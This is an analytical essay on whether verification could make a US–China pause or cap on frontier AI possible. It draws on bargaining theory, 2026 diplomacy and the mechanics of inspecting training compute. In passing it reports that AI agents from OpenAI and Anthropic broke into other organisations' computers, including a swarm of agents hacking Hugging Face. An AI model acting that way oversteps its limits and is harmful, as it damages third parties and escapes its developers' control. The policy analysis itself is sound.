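# How ready-made verification changes what rival AI powers can agree on

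## Why rivals who fear an AI race may still not agree to slow it

The United States and China build the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Officials in both countries say that humans must keep control of the technology, and many of the people who build it have warned that it could advance faster than their ability to control it. Slower development would allow more time to work on control. Neither country can slow down much on its own, because the other might pull ahead, so the obvious remedy is for both to agree to slow down together. Each would need to know that the other was complying, but most of the work that such an agreement would limit happens inside guarded buildings, on computers that outsiders cannot inspect.

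On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection to a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, quotes the remark and suggests it could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change the American calculation, which is the hopeful reading, or that nothing would.

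An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on which reading is right. Suppose that each power must choose between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. The table scores the four possible results for one power, with higher numbers for better results.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This power restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **This power races** | 3 | 2 |

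This power prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but may still race. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that wants the deal and would keep it therefore still turns it down if it sees only a 60% chance that the rival will show restraint. The rival faces the same choice and may refuse simply because it expects a refusal. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Both sides end up with the no-deal outcome, which here means continued racing, not necessarily war.

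If this power could learn of cheating early enough to rejoin the race only slightly behind, the 0 in the table might become a 1, and the confidence it needs would fall from two-thirds to one half.

Suppose instead that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 rather than 3, assuming a decisive lead in AI is a very large prize, while restraint against a racing rival is still worth 0. Restraint would then be the better choice only if 4*p* were greater than 3*p* + 2, which no probability can satisfy. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but trusting the other side no longer helps, because each would do better by cheating on a partner it trusts. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one or both would later gain by breaking it. To rescue the deal, someone has to make cheating less rewarding.

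One power may also prefer racing to mutual restraint, so that the 4 drops below the 2. It would then have no interest in a deal, and better information about its rival would not change that.

### What a pause or a cap would limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* cited Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as examples and described China as slightly behind.

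Developers train such a model by adjusting an enormous set of internal numbers until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second perform about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

A pause is an agreed halt to specified frontier AI development, such as all training runs above some size. A cap is an agreed upper limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for one training run. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, the developer with 100,000 chips would have to stop after about 23 days. The building, chips and electricity demand would be the same on day 22 as on day 24. Restraint in AI is hard to observe largely because the agreement forbids a certain use of the equipment, and permitted uses can look very similar from outside. Such a cap also limits only computing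 power, so developers who find better training methods will get more capability from the same number of operations.

Companies sometimes pause training on their own. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training of new models in 2026 after their systems broke into other organisations' computers, and both largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Each company could end its halt whenever it liked, but a pause between states would bind both sides for as long as the agreement lasted, and each would want to know that the other was keeping it.

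### Seeing a breach, judging it and answering it

The word "verification" is often used for three different activities, which an example can separate. In this example, two powers have agreed to the cap of 10²⁶ operations and to declare every large training run in advance. Analysts in one country notice that a data centre in the other, of the size described above, has drawn full power for six weeks, though its owner has declared nothing.

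So far this is monitoring, which means collecting information about what the other side is doing. The analysts have not established a breach, because the operator may have spent the six weeks answering paying customers' queries, which the cap allows.

Verification means using monitoring and agreed procedures to judge whether the other side is complying. For example, inspectors might request operating records, which the owner must produce within a fixed number of days, and find a single run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice the limit. The accusing government can then present this finding to the other side and to its own allies.

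Enforcement is what the injured side does next. It might restart its own suspended training or cut off sales of chips.

A country can be good at one of these and bad at the others. If it has plenty of monitoring but no agreed procedure, it will accumulate suspicions that the other side denies. A country with a sound procedure may still have no response prepared when it proves a breach. The verdict also has to come in time. A breakout is a secret advance beyond the agreed limit, meant to gain a decisive lead before the rival can respond. The response window is the time the rival has to respond effectively after discovering the breakout. If inspectors need four months to reach a correct verdict and the window is three months long, the verdict will come too late for an effective response.

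### What verification built in advance might change

Negotiators could agree on limits first and work out how to verify them later. They could instead start talks with ready-made verification capacity, meaning tools, people and procedures that are already tested, available and trusted enough by both sides to use. The case for funding this capacity before a treaty exists rests on three claims, and one could be true even if the others are false.

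One claim is that verification that already exists makes offers of restraint credible. If the reason Bessent gave in September was his real one, a reliable way to confirm that China had paused would remove it. The claim fails if the checks would catch cheating too late, or if the government that gave the reason would rather race.

Ready-made verification is also supposed to shorten talks. After a serious accident, leaders may be open to restraint for only a limited time, and a few months is too short for negotiators who need years to design inspections. But the slow part of the talks may be deciding which systems count as dangerous or what each side gets in return, in which case finished tools would save little time.

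The leader (the side ahead in frontier AI) and the follower (the side behind) may not lose equally from each month without an agreement. Ready-made verification may change which of them loses less by waiting, but it is debatable which side this would favor.

### US–China diplomacy on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed there to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. But the Straits Times reported that the two sides discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything.

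Pressure for something more came from inside the industry. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out the same month. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The signatories warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter didn't define the mechanisms for doing this, as the Center for American Progress points out. "Pacing" can mean a pause, a cap or something milder, which probably made the letter easier to sign.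 Anthropic was somewhat more specific and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Someone who holds both views can recommend that American companies give up some of their lead, but not easily all of it. For him to support a longer slowdown, China would have to slow down too.

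Shortly before, the state broadcaster China Central Television had published a post that observers widely took as a signal of Beijing's own terms. The broadcaster asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition. It also demanded that Washington first show that any rules bind American companies, with third-party audits. The Center for American Progress considers this second condition mostly met, which seems generous, since its main evidence on audits is an Illinois law that will not require them until 2028. The demand does at least show that each side doubts the other's compliance.

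Bessent and He Lifeng, China's senior economic official, met in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue was now in place and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasted this with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold another AI dialogue in November. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

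Trump's objection differs from Bessent's. Bessent blamed China's expected behaviour, a concern that verification could in principle address. Trump was saying that the United States is ahead and prefers to stay there, which sounds much more like the power that has no interest in a deal. His remarks were informal, and he had changed his tone by November, so they should not be given too much weight. Still, they are some evidence that distrust is not the only obstacle.

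The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the meeting, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

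In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, give a timetable or explain how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

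The most definite result concerned weapons. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that their countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The written statements from the talks do not contain the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned human control in general but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's Czech report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes this difference and a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge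 of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has announced any negotiation over a pause or a cap on frontier AI. They have a dialogue, an incident channel whose details are unsettled, an oral understanding about military operations and a promise of guardrails. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The channel could help in an emergency, though such lines have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The channel would do little to verify restraint, because each government would report its own incidents and the two have agreed on no limit that anyone could check.

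Analysts who spoke to The Straits Times in September disagreed about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expected substance "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that the alert system requires both sides only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. Sun is probably right about alerts, which a government can send without giving up much. A cap would ask each side to give up something valuable based on what it believes about the other, so Chen's concern carries more weight there, unless inspection can partly replace trust.

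## The bargaining range and how verification moves its edges

Inspection can help two governments reach a deal only if there are terms that both prefer to no deal. Political scientists call the set of such terms the bargaining range. Each end of the range is one side's reservation point, the worst terms that side would still accept. The usual account comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, when both lose something by fighting and could have settled beforehand.

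### Why a costly war leaves room for a deal

In Fearon's simplest example, two parties have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each of them, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. One party's share can be anywhere between $30 and $70, and the width of that range, $40, is the sum of their costs of fighting.

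In the general version, states A and B dispute a territory, and A's share of it can be anything from 0 to 1. A would win a war with probability *p*. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, in the same units as the territory. A expects *p* − *a* from fighting, so it accepts any larger share. B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so it will let A have any share below *p* + *b*. The range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. If A becomes stronger, both edges move up and A gets better terms, but the width of the range stays the same.

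Fearon measures these costs relative to the stakes, so the same damage counts for less when the winner gains more. This matters for AI, which some people expect to decide who leads the world.

The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently; that leaders dislike gambling, so they prefer a sure half to an even chance of all or nothing; and that the parties can divide the thing in dispute. Fearon considers all three assumptions mild. When an issue is hard to divide, states can use money or trades to make it divisible, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

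Optimism can still keep the parties from seeing the bargaining range. If each party to the $100 dispute is sure it would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

States do fight, so something must stop them from finding or keeping terms inside the range. Fearon's main explanations are that each side has private information and can gain by misrepresenting it, and that one side may later profit from breaking the deal. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, so chance partly decides which disputes end in war. A range makes agreement possible but doesn't determine how likely it is.

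### Putting a race in place of the war

For two AI powers, the no-deal outcome is continued racing, and it is less obvious that racing makes both worse off. Military competition short of war can still be wasteful. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that choose how much to arm as well as whether to attack. A state that arms to deter a rival values the existing peace less because it has to pay for the arms, which gives the rival more to fear and more reason to arm.

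But a missile in a silo earns nothing, while an AI model that a company trains to stay ahead may also write software or help find drugs. The bargaining range therefore depends on the net cost of racing, which is its expense and danger minus the benefits that a pause would give up. Fearon could safely assume that war has a positive cost, but anyone applying his argument to an AI race has to show that the net cost is positive.

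Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two countries, makes the sources of the gain explicit. Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4, and expects half of that control whether the two sides pause or race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. Pausing costs 0.2 and racing costs 0.8. The two outcomes are then worth:

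- mutual pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- mutual race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

Each country gains 1.5 from the pause: 0.9 from the lower chance of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved spending. If racing were no more dangerous and no more expensive than pausing, the gain would be zero, because the pause doesn't change each country's share of control. A government that believed this would have no reason to join.

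Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says that the values placed on survival and control aren't based on evidence, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how large the real gain is.

### An example with a frozen lead

The next example also uses invented numbers. Two powers discuss a deal that would stop frontier development on both sides and freeze the leader's lead at an agreed number of months. They could adjust the lead, for instance by letting the follower keep training for a while after the leader stops. The leader wants a longer lead and the follower a shorter one.

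Suppose both powers expect a race to end with the leader 5 months ahead, and each regards the net harm from racing as equivalent to 2 months of lead. If cheating were impossible, the leader would accept freezing the lead at 3 months or more, and the follower would accept freezing it at 7 months or less. The bargaining range is 4 months wide, which is the sum of the two harms, as in Fearon's model.

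If neither side saw a downside to racing, both edges would be at 5 months and there would be no range. If only the follower saw one, the range would run from 5 to 7 months, and the follower would have to concede extra lead to get the leader to hold back. A freeze at 5 months favours neither side compared with the race they expect, so it appeals to both only if both see a downside to racing.

If the two sides can cheat, a successful secret breakout by the follower would set the leader back 6 months, and one by the leader would set the follower back 4. Let *q* be the chance that the other side cheats and gets away with it. A leader that signs an agreement giving it a lead of *L* months can expect to keep only *L* − 6*q*, so it will demand a lead of at least 3 + 6*q* months. By the same reasoning, the follower will accept a lead of at most 7 − 4*q* months.

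| Chance of undetected cheating | Leader accepts at least | Follower accepts at most | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both sides | 3 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 50% for both sides | 6 months | 5 months | No range |
| 20% for both sides | 4.2 months | 6.2 months | 2 months |
| 20% for the follower, 50% for the leader | 4.2 months | 5 months | 0.8 months |

At a 50% chance of undetected cheating, the leader wants at least 6 months and the follower offers at most 5. No deal is possible, although both would still prefer an honest freeze at 5 months to racing. The bargaining range reopens once that chance falls below 40%. In the last row, inspectors can enter only the follower's facilities. This reassures the leader as much as mutual inspection would, but leaves the follower as worried as it would be with no inspection.

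The width of the range is always 4 months minus what the two sides expect to lose through cheating. Verification can widen the range by reducing those expected losses, but not beyond 4 months, because that figure comes entirely from what the two sides would lose by racing.

The example treats the chance of cheating as fixed, but a state is more likely to cheat if it expects to gain by it. The example also includes what each side fears from the other's cheating but not what it hopes to gain from its own. A state that planned to cheat might sign terms well outside its range in the table.

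### What moving the edges does to a deal

The most valuable way verification can help an agreement is by creating a bargaining range where there was none. It does this here when the chance of undetected cheating falls from 50% to 20%, but only because an honest freeze already appealed to both sides.

A further fall from 20% to 10% widens the range to 3.6–6.6 months. A freeze at 5 months was already acceptable, so the fall doesn't make agreement newly possible, but the extra width adds a safety margin. If a technical breakthrough led the leader to demand 2.5 months more, the agreement would fail at 20% but survive at 10%.

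Verification can also change which terms the parties settle on. Suppose they split the difference between their reservation points. Under mutual inspection at 20%, they freeze the lead at 5.2 months. If inspectors can enter only the follower's facilities, they freeze it at 4.6 months. The smaller lead only partly compensates the follower for the greater risk that the leader will cheat. After subtracting expected losses from cheating, each side is 0.6 months worse off than under mutual inspection. A leader therefore loses by keeping inspectors out of its own data centres, unless it plans to use the secrecy to cheat.

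Better verification could make a deal more likely but also slower to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) points out that states have to settle terms before they can enforce them, and that conditions that make a deal last can also make states bargain harder, because each will have to live with the terms for longer. The parties also have more to argue about when the range is 4 months than when it is 0.8 months.

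### The argument for building the tools first

The case that ready-made verification capacity widens the range needs all of these premises:

1. Each side would prefer some honest freeze to continued racing.
2. Fear of secret cheating makes the leader demand a larger lead and the follower a smaller one.
3. Inspection makes a secret breakout less likely to succeed.
4. Governments give more weight to tools that already work than to tools that someone promises to build.
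5. Both sides believe what the tools report.
6. Inspection does less harm by revealing secrets than it does good by reducing the fear of cheating.

It is hard to dispute that fear of being cheated affects what each side demands, since this follows for any government that cheating would hurt. The claim that inspection makes breakout harder has reasonable support. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses safeguards in AI chips that could prove or restrict how owners use the chips. It compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. The paper concludes that a deal that relies on verification would probably be more stable, even though its members could defect suddenly, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. This conclusion applies only to deals that would address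 the original dangers if nobody compromised the verification.

Readiness matters because governments have to judge tools they have not yet seen working. In the frozen-lead example, the tools that would cut the chance of undetected cheating from 50% to 20% might exist only as plans. If both sides think the plans are as likely to succeed as to fail, the average chance of undetected cheating is 35%, which puts the reservation points at 5.1 and 5.6 months. The range is then half a month wide, compared with 2 months if the tools were finished. If both sides thought the plans had less than a one-in-three chance of success, there would be no range.

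Negotiators could also handle that doubt by signing a deal that takes effect only when both sides have tested the tools. Neither side would risk much by signing, and the bargaining range would be as wide as with finished tools, but the two powers would keep racing until the deal took effect. Where such a deal is possible, the main effect of building the tools first is that restraint starts sooner. Where leaders refuse to sign anything that depends on an invention, building the tools first widens the range.

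Both powers must trust a verification system for it to have its full value. Suppose that engineers in the leading country build an excellent system, but the follower suspects them of leaving a way around it and still puts the leader's chance of undetected cheating at 50%. The reservation points are then 4.2 and 5 months, the same as if nobody had inspected the leader. A system that one power develops alone and presents to the other as finished could lose more than half its value in this way.

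Inspection may also reveal too much. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a technically better monitor can therefore leave less room for agreement. This is an example of his central claim that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. He also identifies a limit on what verification can do, which bears on the first of the six premises.

### Whether the two sides share an interest in restraint

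Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, wrote in August 2026 that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." He assumes a bargaining range without trying to establish that one exists. He analyzes a modest deal in which each power declares its large training runs in advance, so that both get warning but neither accepts a limit.

Even this deal appeals to both sides only if both expect development to continue and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. The burden of an emergency effort to catch up must also outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a large enough lead brings a permanent and decisive advantage, the follower may welcome warning, but the leader has no incentive to take part.

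The frozen-lead example supports his point. Suppose the leader expects racing to stretch its lead to 12 months, while the follower still expects 5. Even with perfect inspection, the leader now demands at least 10 months and the follower still accepts at most 7, so they remain 3 months apart. The problem is the same as with the two optimists who each expected to win the $100, because the two sides disagree about how the race would turn out.

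If the follower came to share the leader's forecast, it would accept a gap of up to 14 months, and the bargaining range would reappear, from 10 to 14 months. The bargain would be politically odd because the follower would have to agree to fall further behind. A simple freeze at today's gap could not achieve this widening.

A country that is confident of winning can still share its rival's interest in a pause. Gan's model assumes that a pause and a race give each country the same share of control. If the leader were instead certain to win complete control by racing, and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, racing would be worth 0.6 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 2.2, to the leader. That is still less than the 2.5 it gets from a mutual pause, because racing carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. The leader would prefer to race only if it estimated that chance at below 34%.

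The exact threshold means little because the inputs are invented, but it shows that the disagreement depends on how dangerous the leader thinks the race is. Daley's point holds for a leader that expects to win and thinks the race is fairly safe, but a leader that expects to win may still want a deal if it fears losing control of what it builds.

Experts disagree about how dangerous it is to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long period of uncertainty about how far rivals have got, and argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety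 and security, which invites accidents, misuse or war. A government that agrees with Kreps might see slower development as a drawback of the deal, while one that agrees with Brundage would see it as the main benefit.

Fearon, who also contributed to the collection, doubts that AGI would allow a state to disarm a nuclear rival or reliably block its missiles. If he is right, an AI lead is less decisive than in Daley's worst case, and the leader gives up less by stopping. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that Washington and Beijing would share. His argument makes a bargaining range more plausible. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, and a president who thinks the lead is decisive will bargain as if it is.

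Trump's remarks in September suggest that he may be the reluctant leader Daley describes. Daley is right about the limits of verification, and the premise that both sides want some freeze is the least certain of the six. But other things could still make them want one. For example, an accident that frightened both governments would make them see racing as more dangerous, and could create a bargaining range that inspections cannot.

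### What the pause would aim at, and who would end it

Both governments might fear the race and still be unable to say what they want instead. In March 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, listed questions he wished supporters of a pause would answer. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces the list. He asks what specific objective a US–China pause would have to meet, who would decide that it had been met, and what would happen if only one party thought so. He also asks whether the United States would have to stop investors from funding AI laboratories abroad and researchers from moving there, restrictions he calls common features of autocratic regimes. He asks, too, whether every country able to host large data centres would have to join.

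The answers to these questions affect both powers' reservation points. A leader might accept a frozen lead of 4 months for two years but refuse the same lead for twenty. Until the parties know roughly how long the freeze would last, neither can say what its worst acceptable terms are. Controls on money and people make an agreement less attractive, so they also narrow the bargaining range. If the leader found them as bad as losing 2 months of lead, its minimum acceptable lead in the example without cheating would rise from 3 months to 5. A third country that kept developing AI would make the freeze worth less to both powers.

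In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when limits should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a state can leave before the goal has been reached. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, let either party withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. Such clauses can cause disputes. Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still do not recognise the withdrawal that North Korea announced in 2003.

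Finke recommends that a cap on training compute last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the deal for two more years or let it end. Any party could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases that notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months.

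This gives Ball a procedure and a date but postpones his main question. Finke assesses possible conditions by how accurately they track the real danger and how easily the parties could verify them. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly, while progress in safety research is more informative but harder to verify. Finke gives no rating on either criterion to the option of writing the conditions later, since there are no conditions yet to rate. Postponement may still be sensible, because a five-year term is definite enough for each side to estimate its reservation point, even if nobody yet knows what will follow.

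Ready-made verification of the cap would do little to fill this gap. Finke notes that the tools for verifying compliance with the limits might have little overlap with those for verifying that the limits can safely be relaxed. For example, inspectors could prove that nobody has trained a large model without learning whether such a model would be safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against AI far more capable than people, proposes a decision-making Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. This reflects where the power lies, but a council of two has no majority when its members disagree. If ending the pause requires both votes, the follower can keep the leader's advantage frozen for as long as it likes, so the leader will demand a larger lead before it signs. If one vote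 is enough, the leader could restart whenever that suits it, so the follower will accept only a smaller lead.

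## The commitment problem and what verification can do about it

Even a deal inside the bargaining range can fail because of a commitment problem, which Fearon distinguishes from problems caused by secrecy. In his examples, neither state has private information and each fully understands the other's motives, but at least one would gain by breaking the deal and no higher authority could stop it.

He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they left each other alone than have a gunfight. Both would welcome a truce, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep each other honest by retaliating when one cheats, but here the victim may be dead and unable to retaliate.

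Politicians who discuss an AI pause tend to ask only whether the other side would comply. Vice President JD Vance, like Bessent, raised this doubt about China when an interviewer asked him about a pause. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes his answer as an example of how hard it is to trust an adversary's word. With perfect inspections, Vance could know whether China had paused this month, but he would still have to guess what China would do in two years, when it might have more to gain by racing.

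Lack of information is also an obstacle, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that uncertainty about a rival's AI makes agreement harder. But better information doesn't always bring agreement. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) notes that Britain learned more about Hitler's aims during 1939 and became surer that it could not satisfy him. He also doubts that ignorance explains long civil wars, since after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other well.

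### How a shift in power spoils a promise

Powell imagines two sides that divide a stream of benefits every year. Neither can commit to a future division, and either can fight at any time to secure a share for good, though fighting destroys part of the total. One side is weak now and will be stronger later.

To keep the peace, the weak side has to offer the strong side at least what the strong side could get by fighting today. Handing over everything this year may not be enough, so the weak side must also promise a share of later years. But by then it will be stronger, and it won't accept less than it could win by fighting. Both sides know this when they negotiate, so a promise to accept less isn't credible. If the credible part of the offer is worth less than fighting now, the strong side fights before the weak side grows stronger.

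Suppose that fighting destroys a fifth of what is in dispute, that the rising state has a 40% chance of winning today, and that both sides care mainly about the long run. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, so fighting now would get it 48% of the total on average (0.6 × 0.8). If the rising state's chance will grow to 60%, it will later insist on 48% by the same calculation. That leaves 52% for the declining state, so it waits. If the rising state's chance will grow to 70%, it will insist on 56% and leave only 44%, so the declining state fights now.

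Powell's general condition for a breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ is what the rising side can secure by fighting, M₂ is the same for the declining side, B is the total value to be divided, and δ is the weight that both sides put on the next period compared with this one. The left-hand side measures the shift in power from one period to the next, and the right-hand side is the surplus that a peaceful deal would save. Talks fail when the shift is larger than the surplus.

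The same reasoning applies to a race instead of a war. In the earlier frozen-lead example, both powers expected a race to end with the leader 5 months ahead. Because racing would harm both, the leader would have settled for a lead as small as 3 months, and the follower would have accepted one as large as 7. Suppose they sign a cap on training runs that leaves the follower free to build data centres. If, after two years, the new data centres reduced the expected result of a race from 5 months to 2, the follower would then accept a lead of at most 4. That is still better for the leader than racing at the start, so it can sign. If the data centres would instead let the follower catch up completely, the follower would accept a lead of at most 2 months, and the leader should race now. The leader can tolerate a shift of up to 4 months, which is the width of the original bargaining range.

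Inspectors could count every chip correctly without changing these figures, because the follower has kept to the agreement.

Powell finds the same mechanism where striking first brings an advantage. A state that holds back shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Similarly, a country that keeps to a pause for another month gives its rival another month to break out. Powell also argues that indivisible prizes do not in themselves explain why states fight. Two states could draw lots for such a prize, at the odds a war would give them, and avoid the losses of war. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem. This would apply to supremacy in AI if only one country could hold it.

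### Cheating, leaving and asking for more

Gan cites Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition of arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. On this view, rivals can make a deal without ending their rivalry. Each side signs because the terms serve its interests, and either may later find that they no longer do. If that happens, an AI deal could fail through secret cheating, open withdrawal or renegotiation.

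A secret cheat stays in the deal while it attempts a breakout. The plan depends on the rival's ignorance, so verification addresses it directly.

A party can withdraw openly even if its rival knows everything it is doing. After two years under the cap, the follower in the example might give proper notice, leave and start training on its new data centres, and inspectors would have no breach to report. Inspectors could still make the notice period more useful by detecting secret preparations. The four months that Finke proposes would be worth little if the departing side had already spent six months preparing in secret. Inspectors could also help negotiators limit what each side builds up while the deal lasts. A ceiling on new data centres could keep the shift in the example below four months, but the leader would have to be able to check it.

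Theory offers some support for watching such build-ups. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. In their model, if those investments are perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters them and peace prevails. If investments can stay hidden, a state may try to complete them before its rival can stop it, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Data centres don't fit this model well, because companies build them for profit and a threat to punish a rival's ordinary economic growth would be hard to believe.

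A side that has gained during the deal may also stay in and ask for better terms. In the version of the example where a race would now leave the leader only 2 months ahead, the follower prefers racing to a freeze at 5 months, so it can threaten to leave unless the leader accepts 4 months or less. The leader would now accept any positive lead, so it has good reason to give way. Fearon explains preventive war in much the same way, by the rising state's inability to commit to moderating its later demands. Accurate records would stop the follower from exaggerating its new strength, which might shorten the argument, but they wouldn't weaken a demand based on real strength.

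### From a breach to a response

Even against secret cheating, verification supports a promise only if somebody detects the breach in time and establishes who was responsible. The victim's response must also be one it would actually choose after the breach.

Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting a breach in time and can attribute 90% of the breaches they detect, and the victim responds to half of those they attribute. The cheater then faces a 36% chance of a response. Perfect detection would raise this only to 45%. If detection stayed at 80% but the victim responded to 90% of attributed breaches, the chance would rise to 65%.

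Violations are harder to detect than in nuclear arms control. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no physical traces. Inspectors who visit only occasionally may therefore learn little about what the chips did last month. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work on site beside the staff of laboratories and data centres. It claims that hiding an unapproved training run from them would be like getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That is plausible for data centres the inspectors know about, but they could miss a training run at one they don't.

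A strict pause is easier to check than a cap. Under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations, a run at the earlier data centre with 100,000 chips would become illegal in less than six hours, so almost any frontier training there would be a breach. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, the same run would be legal for 23 days, and inspectors would have to measure how much computation it had used as well as detect it. The owner could also divide the work into several runs, each starting from the model the last one produced, so the rules would have to define when two runs count as one.

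The cap also leaves less time than the pause to detect a breach. A breakout that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take this data centre 46 days. Nearly all of those days would breach the pause, but only the last 23 would breach the cap. With a million chips, the breach of the cap would last little more than two days.

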